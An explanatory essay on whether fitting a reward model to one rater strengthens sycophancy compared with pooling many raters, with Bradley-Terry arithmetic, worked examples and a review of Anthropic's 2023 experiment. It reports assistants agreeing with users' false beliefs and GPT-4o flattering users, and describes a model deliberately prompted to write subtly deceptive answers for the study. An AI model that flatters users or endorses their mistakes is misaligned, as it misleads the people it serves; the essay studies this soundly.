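# Does fitting a reward model to one rater strengthen the bias toward agreement that pooling many raters weakens?

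## Background: sycophancy, reward models and fitting them to one rater or many

Companies train AI chat assistants partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and these people, called raters, sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. For example, a user might write that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis. One answer confirms the belief and adds a plausible story about worn cartilage, while another explains why the belief is mistaken. If raters pick the confirming answer often enough, the assistant learns to confirm what users believe. Fitting the training signal to a single user, instead of to thousands of people together, might strengthen that tendency, or it might change little because the thousands may already prefer answers that agree with them.

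The knuckle example comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that carrots improve night vision and that vaccines are dangerous. For each one, they had a language model write a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and a helpful answer that corrected it.

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with, validates or flatters a user where the situation calls for correction or qualification. Agreement bias is the tendency of a rater, or of a program that scores answers, to favour the answer that agrees with the user when the answers are otherwise equally good.

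*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses simple arithmetic to distinguish genuine from sycophantic agreement. A model should agree with a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 6, but not with one who believes it is 5. Agreement with the wrong answer counts as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, since otherwise the model may be unable to do the sum. In the model's early layers, the internal directions for the two kinds of agreement almost coincide, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity falls to about 0.07, and pushing a model along one direction leaves the other behaviour largely unchanged. So training could in principle discourage sycophantic agreement without making an assistant contrary.

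Sycophancy is harder to identify outside arithmetic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, whether about facts, opinions or self-assessments. Respecting a genuine preference, or acknowledging an experience that nobody else can check, can be appropriate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires three conditions: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward it, and the shift makes the answer less accurate or less sound. By this definition, an assistant that would have made the same mistake without a cue is not sycophantic.

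Much of the evidence avoids the hard cases by using false-stance prompts, in which the user states or implies something untrue. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) formally define a model's sycophancy as the average rate at which its answers endorse the user's stance on such prompts. The stance can be explicit ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or implied by the framing, as when a user asks why so-called experts lie about the climate. The measure is clear-cut because every endorsement counts as a failure, but it leaves out flattery and most of the contested questions on which people might reasonably want support.

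### From choices to a reward model

Training an assistant involves far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore collect a limited set of comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a program that scores any answer by how much people would prefer it (some papers say "preference model"). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

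P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A. Fitting means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

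Agreement bias can be measured on this scale by the agreement weight, which is the extra reward an answer earns for agreeing with the user when everything else is held fixed. Suppose that on the knuckle prompt the correcting answer leads by 0.8 on accuracy and everything else except agreement. A rater without the bias would choose it 69% of the time. An agreement weight of 0.5 would shrink the lead to 0.3 and the share to 57%, so the rater would still choose the correcting answer more often than not. With an agreement weight of 1.2, the agreeing answer would lead by 0.4 and win 60% of the time. The reward tilt is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers on a false-stance prompt. Here it is −0.3 with the smaller weight and +0.4 with the larger one.

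The sign of the tilt matters because the language model is then trained on the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the training loop. The language model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals from several sources rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of this loop, in which training maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training pushes harder toward high reward. At the optimum, each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(βr), where r is its reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

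Suppose the starting model agrees with the knuckle claim 20% of the time, and that all its agreeing answers get one reward and all its correcting answers another. With β at 5, a tilt of +0.4 raises agreement to about 65%, and a tilt of −0.3 lowers it to about 5%. A modest difference between two raters can therefore produce a large difference between two assistants if one rater's tilt is positive and the other's is negative.

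Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without further training. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Raising N has much the same effect as raising β. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the user sees an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N samples agrees. If the model agrees 20% of the time, this happens 83% of the time for N = 8. Real effects are milder because the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap.

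### Why fit a reward model to one person

A pooled reward model is fitted to the labels of many raters, with no record of who chose what. A one-rater reward model is fitted to one person's labels, or starts from a shared model and adapts to them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. Both models use the same formula and fitting method, but the one-rater model's data contains only that rater's comparisons. They note that, in theory, the one-rater model personalises as well as any model can, given enough data from the rater.

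Developers want such models because people disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies that expressed different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. The English replies of 21 leading language models covered only a small part of that range and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

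Pooling does not represent this kind of disagreement well. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, show that an unrestricted pooled model reproduces the vote share on the comparisons it learns from. If 80 of 100 raters prefer a long summary to a short one, the model predicts an 80% chance that any given rater prefers the long one. That is roughly right for the 80 but badly wrong for the 20, and the fit for the minority gets worse as the majority grows. Best-of-N selection would then give all 100 the long summary. Li and colleagues allow that pooling may be reasonable for shared preferences, such as those about factuality and safety. But an ordinary one-rater model fits whatever drove the person's choices, which may include a liking for agreement as well as preferences about style.

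In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI announced the withdrawal in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it also promised more personalisation, reasoning that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference". Users could already give ChatGPT custom instructions, and OpenAI planned to add real-time feedback and a choice of default personalities. Like a separate reward model for each user, these features are meant to serve differing preferences, though they are much more limited.

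### Two rival answers

Fitting a reward model to one person may concentrate a taste for agreement that pooling many raters would dilute. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025), which builds personal reward models, warns that personalisation will teach AI to say what the user most wants to hear, amplifying the sycophancy already present in ordinary models, but it does not test this. One possible reason for the concern is that some people enjoy agreement more than others. In a pool, the choices of raters who prefer a straight answer counteract the choices of those who don't, whereas a model fitted to one person learns only that person's preference. That person is also likely to be judging replies to their own messages, so a reply that endorses the user's mistake endorses the rater's as well. Sharma and colleagues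 suggested a corresponding remedy, aggregating the preferences of more people, as one way to improve a reward model.

Another possible answer is that nearly everyone prefers agreement, so pooled ratings already carry the bias and fitting to one rater adds little. Pooling cancels errors that differ between raters, but not errors they share. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an experiment on personal advice, gives this view some support. Participants rated sycophantic responses higher in quality, and the researchers tested whether the effects of sycophancy depended on traits such as conscientiousness or attitudes to AI. Only one such interaction remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and it concerned how far participants thought themselves in the right, not how they rated the response. The GPT-4o episode also gives the view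 some support. OpenAI had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", even though the feedback came from a very large number of people. However, the update included several other changes, so the episode cannot show how much of the shift came from the ratings.

### What decides between them

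Nobody seems to have fitted reward models to single real people and then measured how sycophantic those models are, so the answer has to be pieced together from separate evidence. Each rater's agreement weight is the population average plus that rater's own deviation from it. Three quantities then determine whether fitting to one rater strengthens the bias toward agreement: the average, the spread of the deviations, and the share of a deviation that a reward model can recover from one person's data.

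A pooled model learns roughly the average of its raters' agreement weights, so if that average is large, pooled models are already sycophantic. The available estimates are mostly small and depend on who did the rating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often raters chose the more and the less agreeable answer, and found gaps of between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points in three datasets. Those figures cover both true and false claims, so they are not strictly agreement weights.

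How far one person's model could differ from the pool depends on how much raters differ in their liking for agreement. A rater who likes agreement more than most would get a more sycophantic assistant, while one who dislikes it would get a blunter one. Individual fitting could therefore strengthen the bias for many people without strengthening it on average. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Of these, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, but a large minority wanted something else.

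Recovery is the least obvious of the three but may matter most, because a spread that no fit can detect has no practical effect. Ryan and colleagues say users usually supply 5 to 15 comparisons each, and the median was 7 among the users they selected from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Few of these comparisons are informative about agreement because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, only a comparison between an agreeing and a correcting answer can move the reward of one relative to the other. In the Chatbot Arena data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the two answers were equally agreeable 51.8% of the time. At that rate, the median user supplies three or four comparisons in which one answer is more agreeable, and in each the user may have picked the agreeing answer because it was shorter or better written. Even fewer of these comparisons involve a false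 claim.

Dong and colleagues also think human raters are unlikely to be more than 90% consistent with themselves, which limits how much any personal model can gain over a good pooled one. More data may not be enough either. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split a fitted reward into a direction common to all raters and a personal deviation for each. On two datasets of real ratings, one with a median of 225 comparisons per person, the personal part did not reliably improve predictions of unseen choices. But their test covered preferences of every kind, and few comparisons depend on agreement, so a rater's agreement weight could be far from the average and barely affect the prediction score.

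## What pooling raters cancels and what it keeps

How much of the bias pooling removes depends on how each rater's agreement weight, wᵢ, divides between the population average and the personal deviation:

wᵢ = μ + dᵢ

Here μ is the average over everyone who might have done the rating, and dᵢ is rater i's deviation from it. The deviations average zero across the population, so they largely cancel in a big pool. If their standard deviation is 0.5, the average deviation among 100 randomly chosen raters will typically be about 0.05 from zero. Pooling does not shrink μ, so hiring ten times as many raters gives a developer a more precise estimate of μ without reducing the bias toward agreement.

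A one-rater model with enough data learns μ + dᵢ. Like the pooled model, it keeps the common part μ, but it also includes the rater's own deviation dᵢ, which is positive for some people and negative for others.

Statisticians used this split years before Eldagla and colleagues applied it to reward models. In *From Social to Individuals*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) modelled crowdsourced comparisons as a common preference plus personal deviations, and added a term for people who habitually click on one side of the screen. They assumed that most raters follow the common preference and a few depart from it strongly. If agreement bias follows that pattern, fitting to one rater would make a large difference for only a few people.

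### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Before training, a language model agrees with the user on 10% of false-stance prompts. The optimisation strength β is 1, and three raters have agreement weights of 0, 1 and 2. The answers differ in nothing else that the raters care about, so each rater's reward tilt equals their agreement weight. (Raters who also value accuracy would have lower tilts, and the same arithmetic would then apply to the tilts.)

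Under the idealised training described earlier, the new rate of agreement is

p′ = p·e^(βw) / (p·e^(βw) + 1 − p)

where p is the original rate and w is the agreement weight. (A covariance theorem by Shapira and colleagues covers the general case, in which rewards also vary among the agreeing answers and among the correcting ones.) For the rater with weight 1, the numerator is 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.272, and 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.9) is 23%. The rater with weight 0 gets an assistant that still agrees 10% of the time, and the rater with weight 2 gets one that agrees 45% of the time. The three assistants average 26%.

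Now suppose the developer fits one Bradley-Terry model to all three raters' labels. The raters pick the agreeing answer over the correcting one 50%, 73% and 88% of the time, which averages 70.4%. The pooled model has only one reward difference to fit to that average, so the difference is the log-odds of 70.4%, or 0.87. Training on a weight of 0.87 gives an assistant that agrees 21% of the time, whoever is using it.

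The table adds two other sets of raters, with the same starting model and the same β.

| Raters' agreement weights | Agreement after one-rater fitting | Average of the three | Weight in the pooled model | Agreement after pooled fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 10%, 23%, 45% | 26% | 0.87 | 21% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 23%, 23%, 23% | 23% | 1 | 23% |
| −1, 0, 1 | 4%, 10%, 23% | 12% | 0 | 10% |

When all three raters have a weight of 1, there are no individual differences for pooling to cancel or for individual fitting to recover, and both methods more than double the rate of sycophancy. This is the extreme version of the view that nearly everyone likes agreement.

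With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the raters' preferences for agreement average to zero, so the pooled model is indifferent to agreement and leaves the assistant at 10%. Individual fitting raises one user's assistant to 23% and lowers another's to 4%. It therefore strengthens the bias for one user and weakens it for another, and most of this difference is lost in the average of 12%.

### Why the average can rise or fall

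In two of the three cases, individual fitting raises average agreement and makes it vary more across users. The average rises even though the personal deviations average zero, because agreement doesn't change linearly with the weight. Starting from 10%, adding a unit of weight raises agreement by 13 percentage points, while removing a unit lowers it by only 6. Users who like agreement therefore gain more of it than users who dislike it lose.

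This asymmetry holds while agreement is rare, because the formula gives an S-shaped curve that steepens up to 50% and flattens after that. If the starting model already agreed on 80% of false-stance prompts, weights of 0, 1 and 2 would give one-rater assistants that agree 80%, 92% and 97% of the time. Their average is 89%, compared with 90% for the pooled assistant. Because these rates are already close to 100%, the assistant fitted to the rater who is indifferent to agreement lowers the average more than the one fitted to the enthusiast raises it.

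When β is 1, individual and pooled fitting give the same average agreement at a starting rate of 50%. At that rate, the formula for trained agreement reduces to σ(w), which is also the rater's chance of picking the agreeing answer. The average over one-rater assistants therefore equals the average choice share, which the pooled model reproduces. If raters differ at all, individual fitting gives a higher average than pooling when the starting rate is below 50% and a lower one when it is above.

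Stronger optimisation can reverse this order. With the first set of raters, again starting from 10% but with β at 5, the one-rater assistants agree 10%, 94% and almost 100% of the time, averaging 68%, while the pooled assistant agrees 89% of the time. The order reverses even though agreement started out rare, because hard training brings agreement close to 100% wherever the reward model has a clearly positive tilt, and the pooled model gives everyone a positive tilt. With weights of −1, 0 and 1, the order does not reverse. The one-rater assistants average 35% and the pooled one stays at 10%.

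Either pooling or individual fitting can therefore produce more sycophancy on average. At high β, the average rate under individual fitting approaches the share of raters whose tilt is positive, while the pooled assistant is either almost always sycophantic or almost never. Pooling would produce more sycophancy in a population where most people mildly prefer agreement. Individual fitting would produce more in an evenly balanced population, at least when the starting model rarely agrees with false claims.

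### Why the pooled model learns 0.87 and not 1

The raters' weights of 0, 1 and 2 average 1, but the pooled model learns 0.87. This is because pooling averages the raters' choice probabilities, which level off as they approach 1. Going from a weight of 0 to 1 raises a rater's chance of picking the agreeing answer by 23 percentage points, while going from 1 to 2 raises it by only 15. The rater with weight 2 therefore raises the pooled weight by less than the rater with weight 0 lowers it.

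The same flattening occurs in medical statistics when patients are grouped by hospital and baseline risk differs between hospitals. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2015) gives a standard approximation for normally distributed differences, which divides the typical group's coefficient by √(1 + 0.35s²), where s² is the variance between groups. For the three raters this predicts 0.90, which is close to the exact 0.87, considering that three evenly spaced weights are not normally distributed. If the standard deviation s across raters were 0.5, the pooled weight would be about 4% too small, and if s were 2, it would be about a third too small.

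If the pooled model in the worked example had learned a weight of 1, its assistant would have agreed 23% of the time instead of 21%. Flattening therefore accounts for about two of the five points between 26% and 21%, and the shape of the curve accounts for the other three.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the effect as a hidden reweighting of people. They show that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, a pooled fit weights each rater in proportion to the variance of that rater's choices, so someone who wavers counts for much more than someone who almost always chooses the same way.

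This can give the pooled model the wrong sign. To adapt their example to agreement, suppose 70 raters in 100 have an agreement weight of 1, and 30 dislike agreement strongly, with a weight of −4. The average weight is −0.5, so the group is against agreement on average. But the agreeing answer still wins 51.7% of the choices because the raters who mildly prefer it outnumber those who strongly dislike it, and the pooled model learns a weight of +0.07. The pooled model can also wrongly lean slightly toward correction when a few people's strong taste for agreement counts for too little. In simulations with AI personas modelled on real users, Aouad and colleagues found that standard pooled fitting disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of comparisons.

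*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no single Bradley-Terry model can represent a mixture of different Bradley-Terry raters, and that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous labels, even with unlimited data. It also shows that the outcome depends on which answers the developer compared. In one example, two equally common types of rater judge three responses, and raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. The weight that a pooled model places on agreement could similarly depend on what else is in the dataset. Knowing who gave each label helps, and one-rater fitting has that information by design.

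### Voting sharpens what pooling flattens

Developers sometimes combine raters in another way, by having several people judge the same pair and keeping only the majority's choice. It is easy to confuse this with pooling, but it has nearly the opposite effect. If each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of preferring the agreeing answer, the chance that at least three of them do is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%

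Majority voting exaggerates whatever lean the raters already have. If each of five raters has a 60% chance of picking the agreeing answer, the majority picks it 68% of the time. A pooled model trained on all five labels separately would learn the 60%, but one trained only on the winning label learns the 68%, and its agreement weight rises from 0.41 to 0.77. If each rater's chance is 40%, the majority picks the agreeing answer 32% of the time, and the weight falls from −0.41 to −0.77.

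A majority vote among the three raters with weights 0, 1 and 2 picks the agreeing answer 81% of the time. A reward model fitted to those votes learns a weight of 1.42, and the resulting assistant agrees on 32% of false-stance prompts, compared with 21% for the pooled assistant and an average of 26% for the one-rater assistants. Whether individual fitting produces more agreement than using many raters can therefore depend on how the raters' judgments are combined.

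Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculated how large this exaggeration is in general. In their model, raters all judge by the same criteria and differ only through random error. A classifier fitted to every individual label recovers the true weights, while one fitted to majority votes gets their proportions right but inflates them all by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters. Their experiments on real data also found that majority labels gave badly calibrated predictions, meaning that the predicted probabilities did not match the actual frequencies.

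Cheng and colleagues found majority voting more robust when the fitted model misdescribes how people choose, as a Bradley-Terry model does when raters differ. But majority voting discards information about whether raters disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that three people had each classified, where the hard distinction was between hateful and merely offensive language. Its results suggest that training on the majority label makes classifiers overconfident on the disputed posts. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that reward models have the same problem.

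For sycophancy, it matters most whether more than half of raters prefer the correction. A vote strengthens the correction when the typical rater can tell that the user is wrong and prefers to see it corrected, but strengthens the error when the typical rater shares the misconception or just likes the supportive answer. Sharma and colleagues compared single raters with five-person votes, so their comparison is more direct evidence about voting than about pooling.

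### Errors that raters share

The figure of 68% assumes that the five raters decide independently. So does the best-known argument for large juries, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters decide independently and each has the same better than 50% chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why the independence assumption usually fails. Even voters who never speak to one another have common influences, such as the same misleading evidence, the same concepts, or a hot and noisy room. These influences correlate their votes, so when one voter makes a mistake, the others are more likely to have made it too. If five raters always choose alike, their majority prefers the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the same as each rater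 alone.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the point into a formula. They write about panels of AI judges, but the arithmetic holds for people as well. Suppose each judge's error is a shared component c plus an independent component u of their own. Averaging J judges gives

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

If the shared component makes up 30% of a single rater's error variance, averaging five raters reduces the error variance to 44% of a single rater's, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 31%, but adding more raters can never bring it below 30%.

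Checking whether the judges agree with each other doesn't reveal the shared component, which shifts every score by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that an auditor cannot identify it from scores alone and needs some outside standard of quality. For agreement bias, false-stance prompts can supply one, because the auditor knows the claim is false whatever the raters think. There is no such standard for flattery or for advice about a quarrel with a friend, so a bias that all raters share could easily be mistaken for good judgement.

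Working conditions are one possible source of shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who rate distressing material for long hours under pressure may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in that state, and it raises their chance of preferring the validating reply by δ, the pooled share preferring that reply rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a 50% share becomes 53%, and the reward difference shifts by 0.12. In the worked example, this shift alone would raise agreement from 10% to about 11% with β at 1, or to about 17% with β at 5.

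In their analysis, a shift in a consistent direction survives pooling even if every rater decides independently, because it belongs to the common part μ, so correlation can't explain the whole effect. Correlation also makes the pool less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry as much information as about 48 independent raters. An accidental lean in a few groups can then be mistaken for a preference shared across the whole pool.

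All of these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate chatbot replies, and most of the evidence of psychological strain concerns content moderators, who do related but different work. They also distinguish their effect from agreement with a user's stated belief, though unconditional validation would often count as sycophancy in the sense used here. Still, their hypothesis shows that the bias raters share need not be a fixed fact about human taste, since some of it could come from how a company organises the work. Fitting to one of those raters would not remove that part either, because the strain would also affect the labels used to train a one-rater model.

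### What a small amount of personal data can recover

Everything so far assumes that a one-rater model has learned its rater's weight exactly. Real users supply only a few comparisons, so the result depends heavily on where the fit starts. A sensible method starts from the pooled model and moves toward the individual only as far as the data justify. Statisticians call this shrinkage, since it shrinks each person's apparent deviation. For an agreement weight, the estimate is approximately

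ŵ = pooled weight + k × (weight suggested by the person's own choices − pooled weight)

k = τ² / (τ² + 4/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of agreement weights across raters, and n is the number of relevant pairs the rater has judged, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The term 4/n is the approximate variance of a log-odds estimated from n choices that are close to evenly split. As raters differ more or the rater makes more choices, k rises from near 0 to near 1, and the estimate moves from the pooled weight toward the rater's own.

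Suppose τ is 0.5 (an assumed figure), the pooled weight is 1, and a rater's true weight is 2. If the weights follow a normal distribution, this rater favors agreement more than about 98% of people do. With five relevant pairs, k is 0.24 and the expected estimate of the rater's weight is about 1.24. With fifty, k is 0.76 and the expected estimate is about 1.76. In the worked example, this rater's assistant would agree on 28% of false-stance prompts after five pairs and 39% after fifty, compared with 45% if the model used the rater's true weight.

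These figures are somewhat optimistic because a rater with a weight of 2 picks the agreeing answer 88% of the time, and such lopsided choices give less information about the exact weight than evenly split ones do. The median Chatbot Arena user described earlier supplies only three or four pairs in which one answer is more agreeable, so k is 0.2 or less.

Shrinkage pulls the estimates for people who dislike agreement toward the pool's average just as much. Someone with a true weight of 0 would have an expected estimate of 0.76 after five pairs, so their assistant would still agree 19% of the time when 10% would suit them. With little data, the main risk of this kind of personalisation is that it mostly gives everyone the pool's bias, slightly adjusted, rather than that it concentrates one person's taste for agreement.

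A fit from scratch doesn't use the pooled weight, so its estimate depends only on the rater's five choices. The rater with a weight of 2 has a 53% chance of picking the agreeing answer all five times, which makes the best-fitting weight infinite. If they pick it four times, the fitted weight is 1.39, and no possible outcome gives an estimate near 2. A rater who is indifferent to agreement has a 19% chance of getting a fitted weight of 1.39 or more, and the same chance of getting −1.39 or less. Developers can prevent infinite weights by penalising large values, but the estimates will still be noisy in both directions.

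That noise can raise average sycophancy even if people don't differ. Suppose three raters all have a true weight of 1, but chance gives their fitted models weights of 0, 1 and 2. Their assistants will agree 10%, 23% and 45% of the time, for an average of 26% instead of 23%, just as if the differences were real. So if an experiment found that one-rater models were more sycophantic on average, researchers would need to rule out estimation error before attributing the result to individual tastes.

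Shrinkage has been useful on real ratings, though for a different quantity. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) estimated how a shared reward model's scores translate into the 0-to-100 ratings given by each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings. Raj fitted a baseline and a slope for each person and shrank both toward the average using the formula τ² / (τ² + V), where V is the variance of the individual estimate. This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, while separate unshrunk fits reached 23.7. The advantage over unshrunk fits was larger when data were scarce. Shrinkage beat the pooled version from five ratings per person, although it did slightly worse at around three. Unshrunk fits needed 20 ratings per person to match the pooled version.

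These thresholds show that a few ratings can be enough to learn something about a person, but they probably overstate how easily agreement weights can be learned. Most of Raj's improvement came from the baselines, which capture how generously or harshly someone rates, and every rating provides information about that. A baseline adds the same amount to both answers in a comparison, so it cannot affect which one wins. Positive slopes can widen or narrow a tilt that the shared model already has, but they cannot reverse it. Five ratings may also include only one pair, or none, in which agreement and correction compete.

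## Anthropic's 2023 experiment: single raters against five-person votes

Much of the research on why people's ratings make assistants sycophantic starts from a study that Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, first released in October 2023. It includes an early direct comparison of single raters with groups. The team reasoned that if people reliably prefer the truth, developers could improve a reward model just by collecting more ratings.

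### How the experiment worked

About half of the 266 misconceptions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, and from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The team sorted the claims into eight difficulty levels by the probability that the model Claude 2 gave to each being true, a rough stand-in for how likely a person is to believe it. "Money is the only form of wealth" is in the easiest level, and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" is in the hardest. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims a probability below 1%, so roughly the first six levels differ only in how far below 1% their probabilities are.

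In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks what the assistant thinks. The researchers wanted to see how people would cope with a highly capable but sycophantic model, so they took a version of Claude 1.3 without honesty or harmlessness training and instructed it to deceive people subtly. They sampled 4,096 sycophantic answers per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The answer about the sun claims that it only looks white in NASA's photos because of camera filters. The same version of Claude wrote the corrections, but Sharma and colleagues describe no such selection for them, so the false answers had an advantage. The results therefore don't estimate how often an ordinary sycophantic answer would win.

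The raters were crowd workers who had passed two rounds of screening. They saw the prompt with both answers and picked the better one, and were told not to check facts elsewhere. Five people judged each pair, making 1,330 choices in total.

### What the raters chose

Raters usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. In the 2023 version, Sharma and colleagues reported that the average crowd-worker preferred the sycophantic answer in over 35% of the hardest cases. They plotted the average rater and the five-person majority at every difficulty level, but the text gives no figure for the majority or the gap. They wrote only that aggregating several people's preferences "improves the quality of feedback", and that removing sycophancy entirely with non-expert raters might still be hard. The final version, from May 2025, drops both the 35% figure and the remark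 about improvement, though it still recommends aggregating more people's preferences. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much voting helps.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about one-rater models than it appears. The average rater's rate is the share of all 1,330 choices (or of those at one difficulty level) that favoured the sycophantic answer, so it describes ordinary pooling just as well as a typical individual.

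Evidence about fitting a reward model to one rater would have to come from differences between the raters. An appendix plots each crowd-worker's accuracy (how often they chose the correction) against the number of pairs they judged, but gives no values. Much of the variation in such a plot could be chance. If someone's long-run accuracy is 70%, their observed accuracy will typically differ from it by about 20 percentage points over five pairs and about 5 points over a hundred.

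Still, this kind of data would suit one-rater fitting unusually well because every pair contrasts a response that agrees with one that corrects. If agreement weights had the standard deviation of 0.5 assumed earlier, a model fitted to a hundred such pairs would recover more than 80% of a rater's deviation from the average. Sharma and colleagues did not fit models to individual raters, but doing so would be worthwhile.

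### Would more raters help?

Whether a larger vote helps depends on how the errors are spread across the misconceptions. Suppose each rater independently chooses the sycophantic answer 35% of the time on every hard pair. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a majority of five would choose it 24% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 6% of the time.

But the same 35% could also be an average, if 60% of people preferred the false, sycophantic answer on half of the pairs and only 10% did on the other half. A majority of five would then still choose the sycophantic answer 35% of the time, because voting would lower the rate on the second half about as much as it raised it on the first. With 25 raters the rate would rise to 42%, which is worse than asking one person.

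The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. The remark in the 2023 version suggests that, overall, the typical rater was right on most pairs. Voting could still have made things worse on a minority of misconceptions, and I expect most of those to be in the hardest levels.

Lay judgement can work well when people make different mistakes. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from the headline and opening sentences. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups correlated with those of professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. But nobody had written those articles specifically to persuade the raters, or picked the most convincing of 4,096 versions, and a persuasive falsehood can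 lead many raters to make the same mistake.

Some of the supposed errors may also be correct judgements, since Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. The hardest level, for example, includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a careful rater could defend. Debatable claims probably cluster in the hardest levels, since Claude 2 would tend to give them higher probabilities. They would raise the apparent rate of sycophantic choices there, and voting would not lower it.

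### Persuasion and the wish for agreement

The raters judged replies to other people's misconceptions, so someone who chose the answer about NASA's filters had no obvious personal reason to want the user to be right. Most likely, the argument convinced them, or they couldn't tell which answer was true and chose the one that read better. The experiment therefore measures how easily people can be persuaded more than how much they want agreement.

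A rater might choose a false reply because it is persuasive or because it is pleasant to hear, and the two would look the same in this data. Raters who are easily persuaded by false arguments need better information, and pooling their choices with those of better-informed people could help. If a rater knows the truth but enjoys hearing otherwise, a reward model fitted to that rater alone would learn to reward replies that satisfy this preference. Sharma and colleagues expected independent raters to give more reliable feedback than the users themselves, so the rates they measured may understate how often people prefer agreement when judging replies to their own mistaken claims.

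The separation isn't perfect, because these are common misconceptions and some raters must have believed them already. For those raters, the sycophantic answer matched their own view as well as the user's. The researchers only asked which answer was better, so nobody can tell how many sycophantic choices came from raters who shared the misconception.

A later experiment, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), avoided factual disputes by using 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared to classical techniques. For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to agree more with the user while keeping the rest similar, and three people chose between the two versions. The majority preferred the more agreeable version about 50% of the time, so these raters showed no general preference for agreement. However, they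 too were judging replies to someone else, and the rewritten answers could be effusive enough to put people off.

### What the reward model preferred

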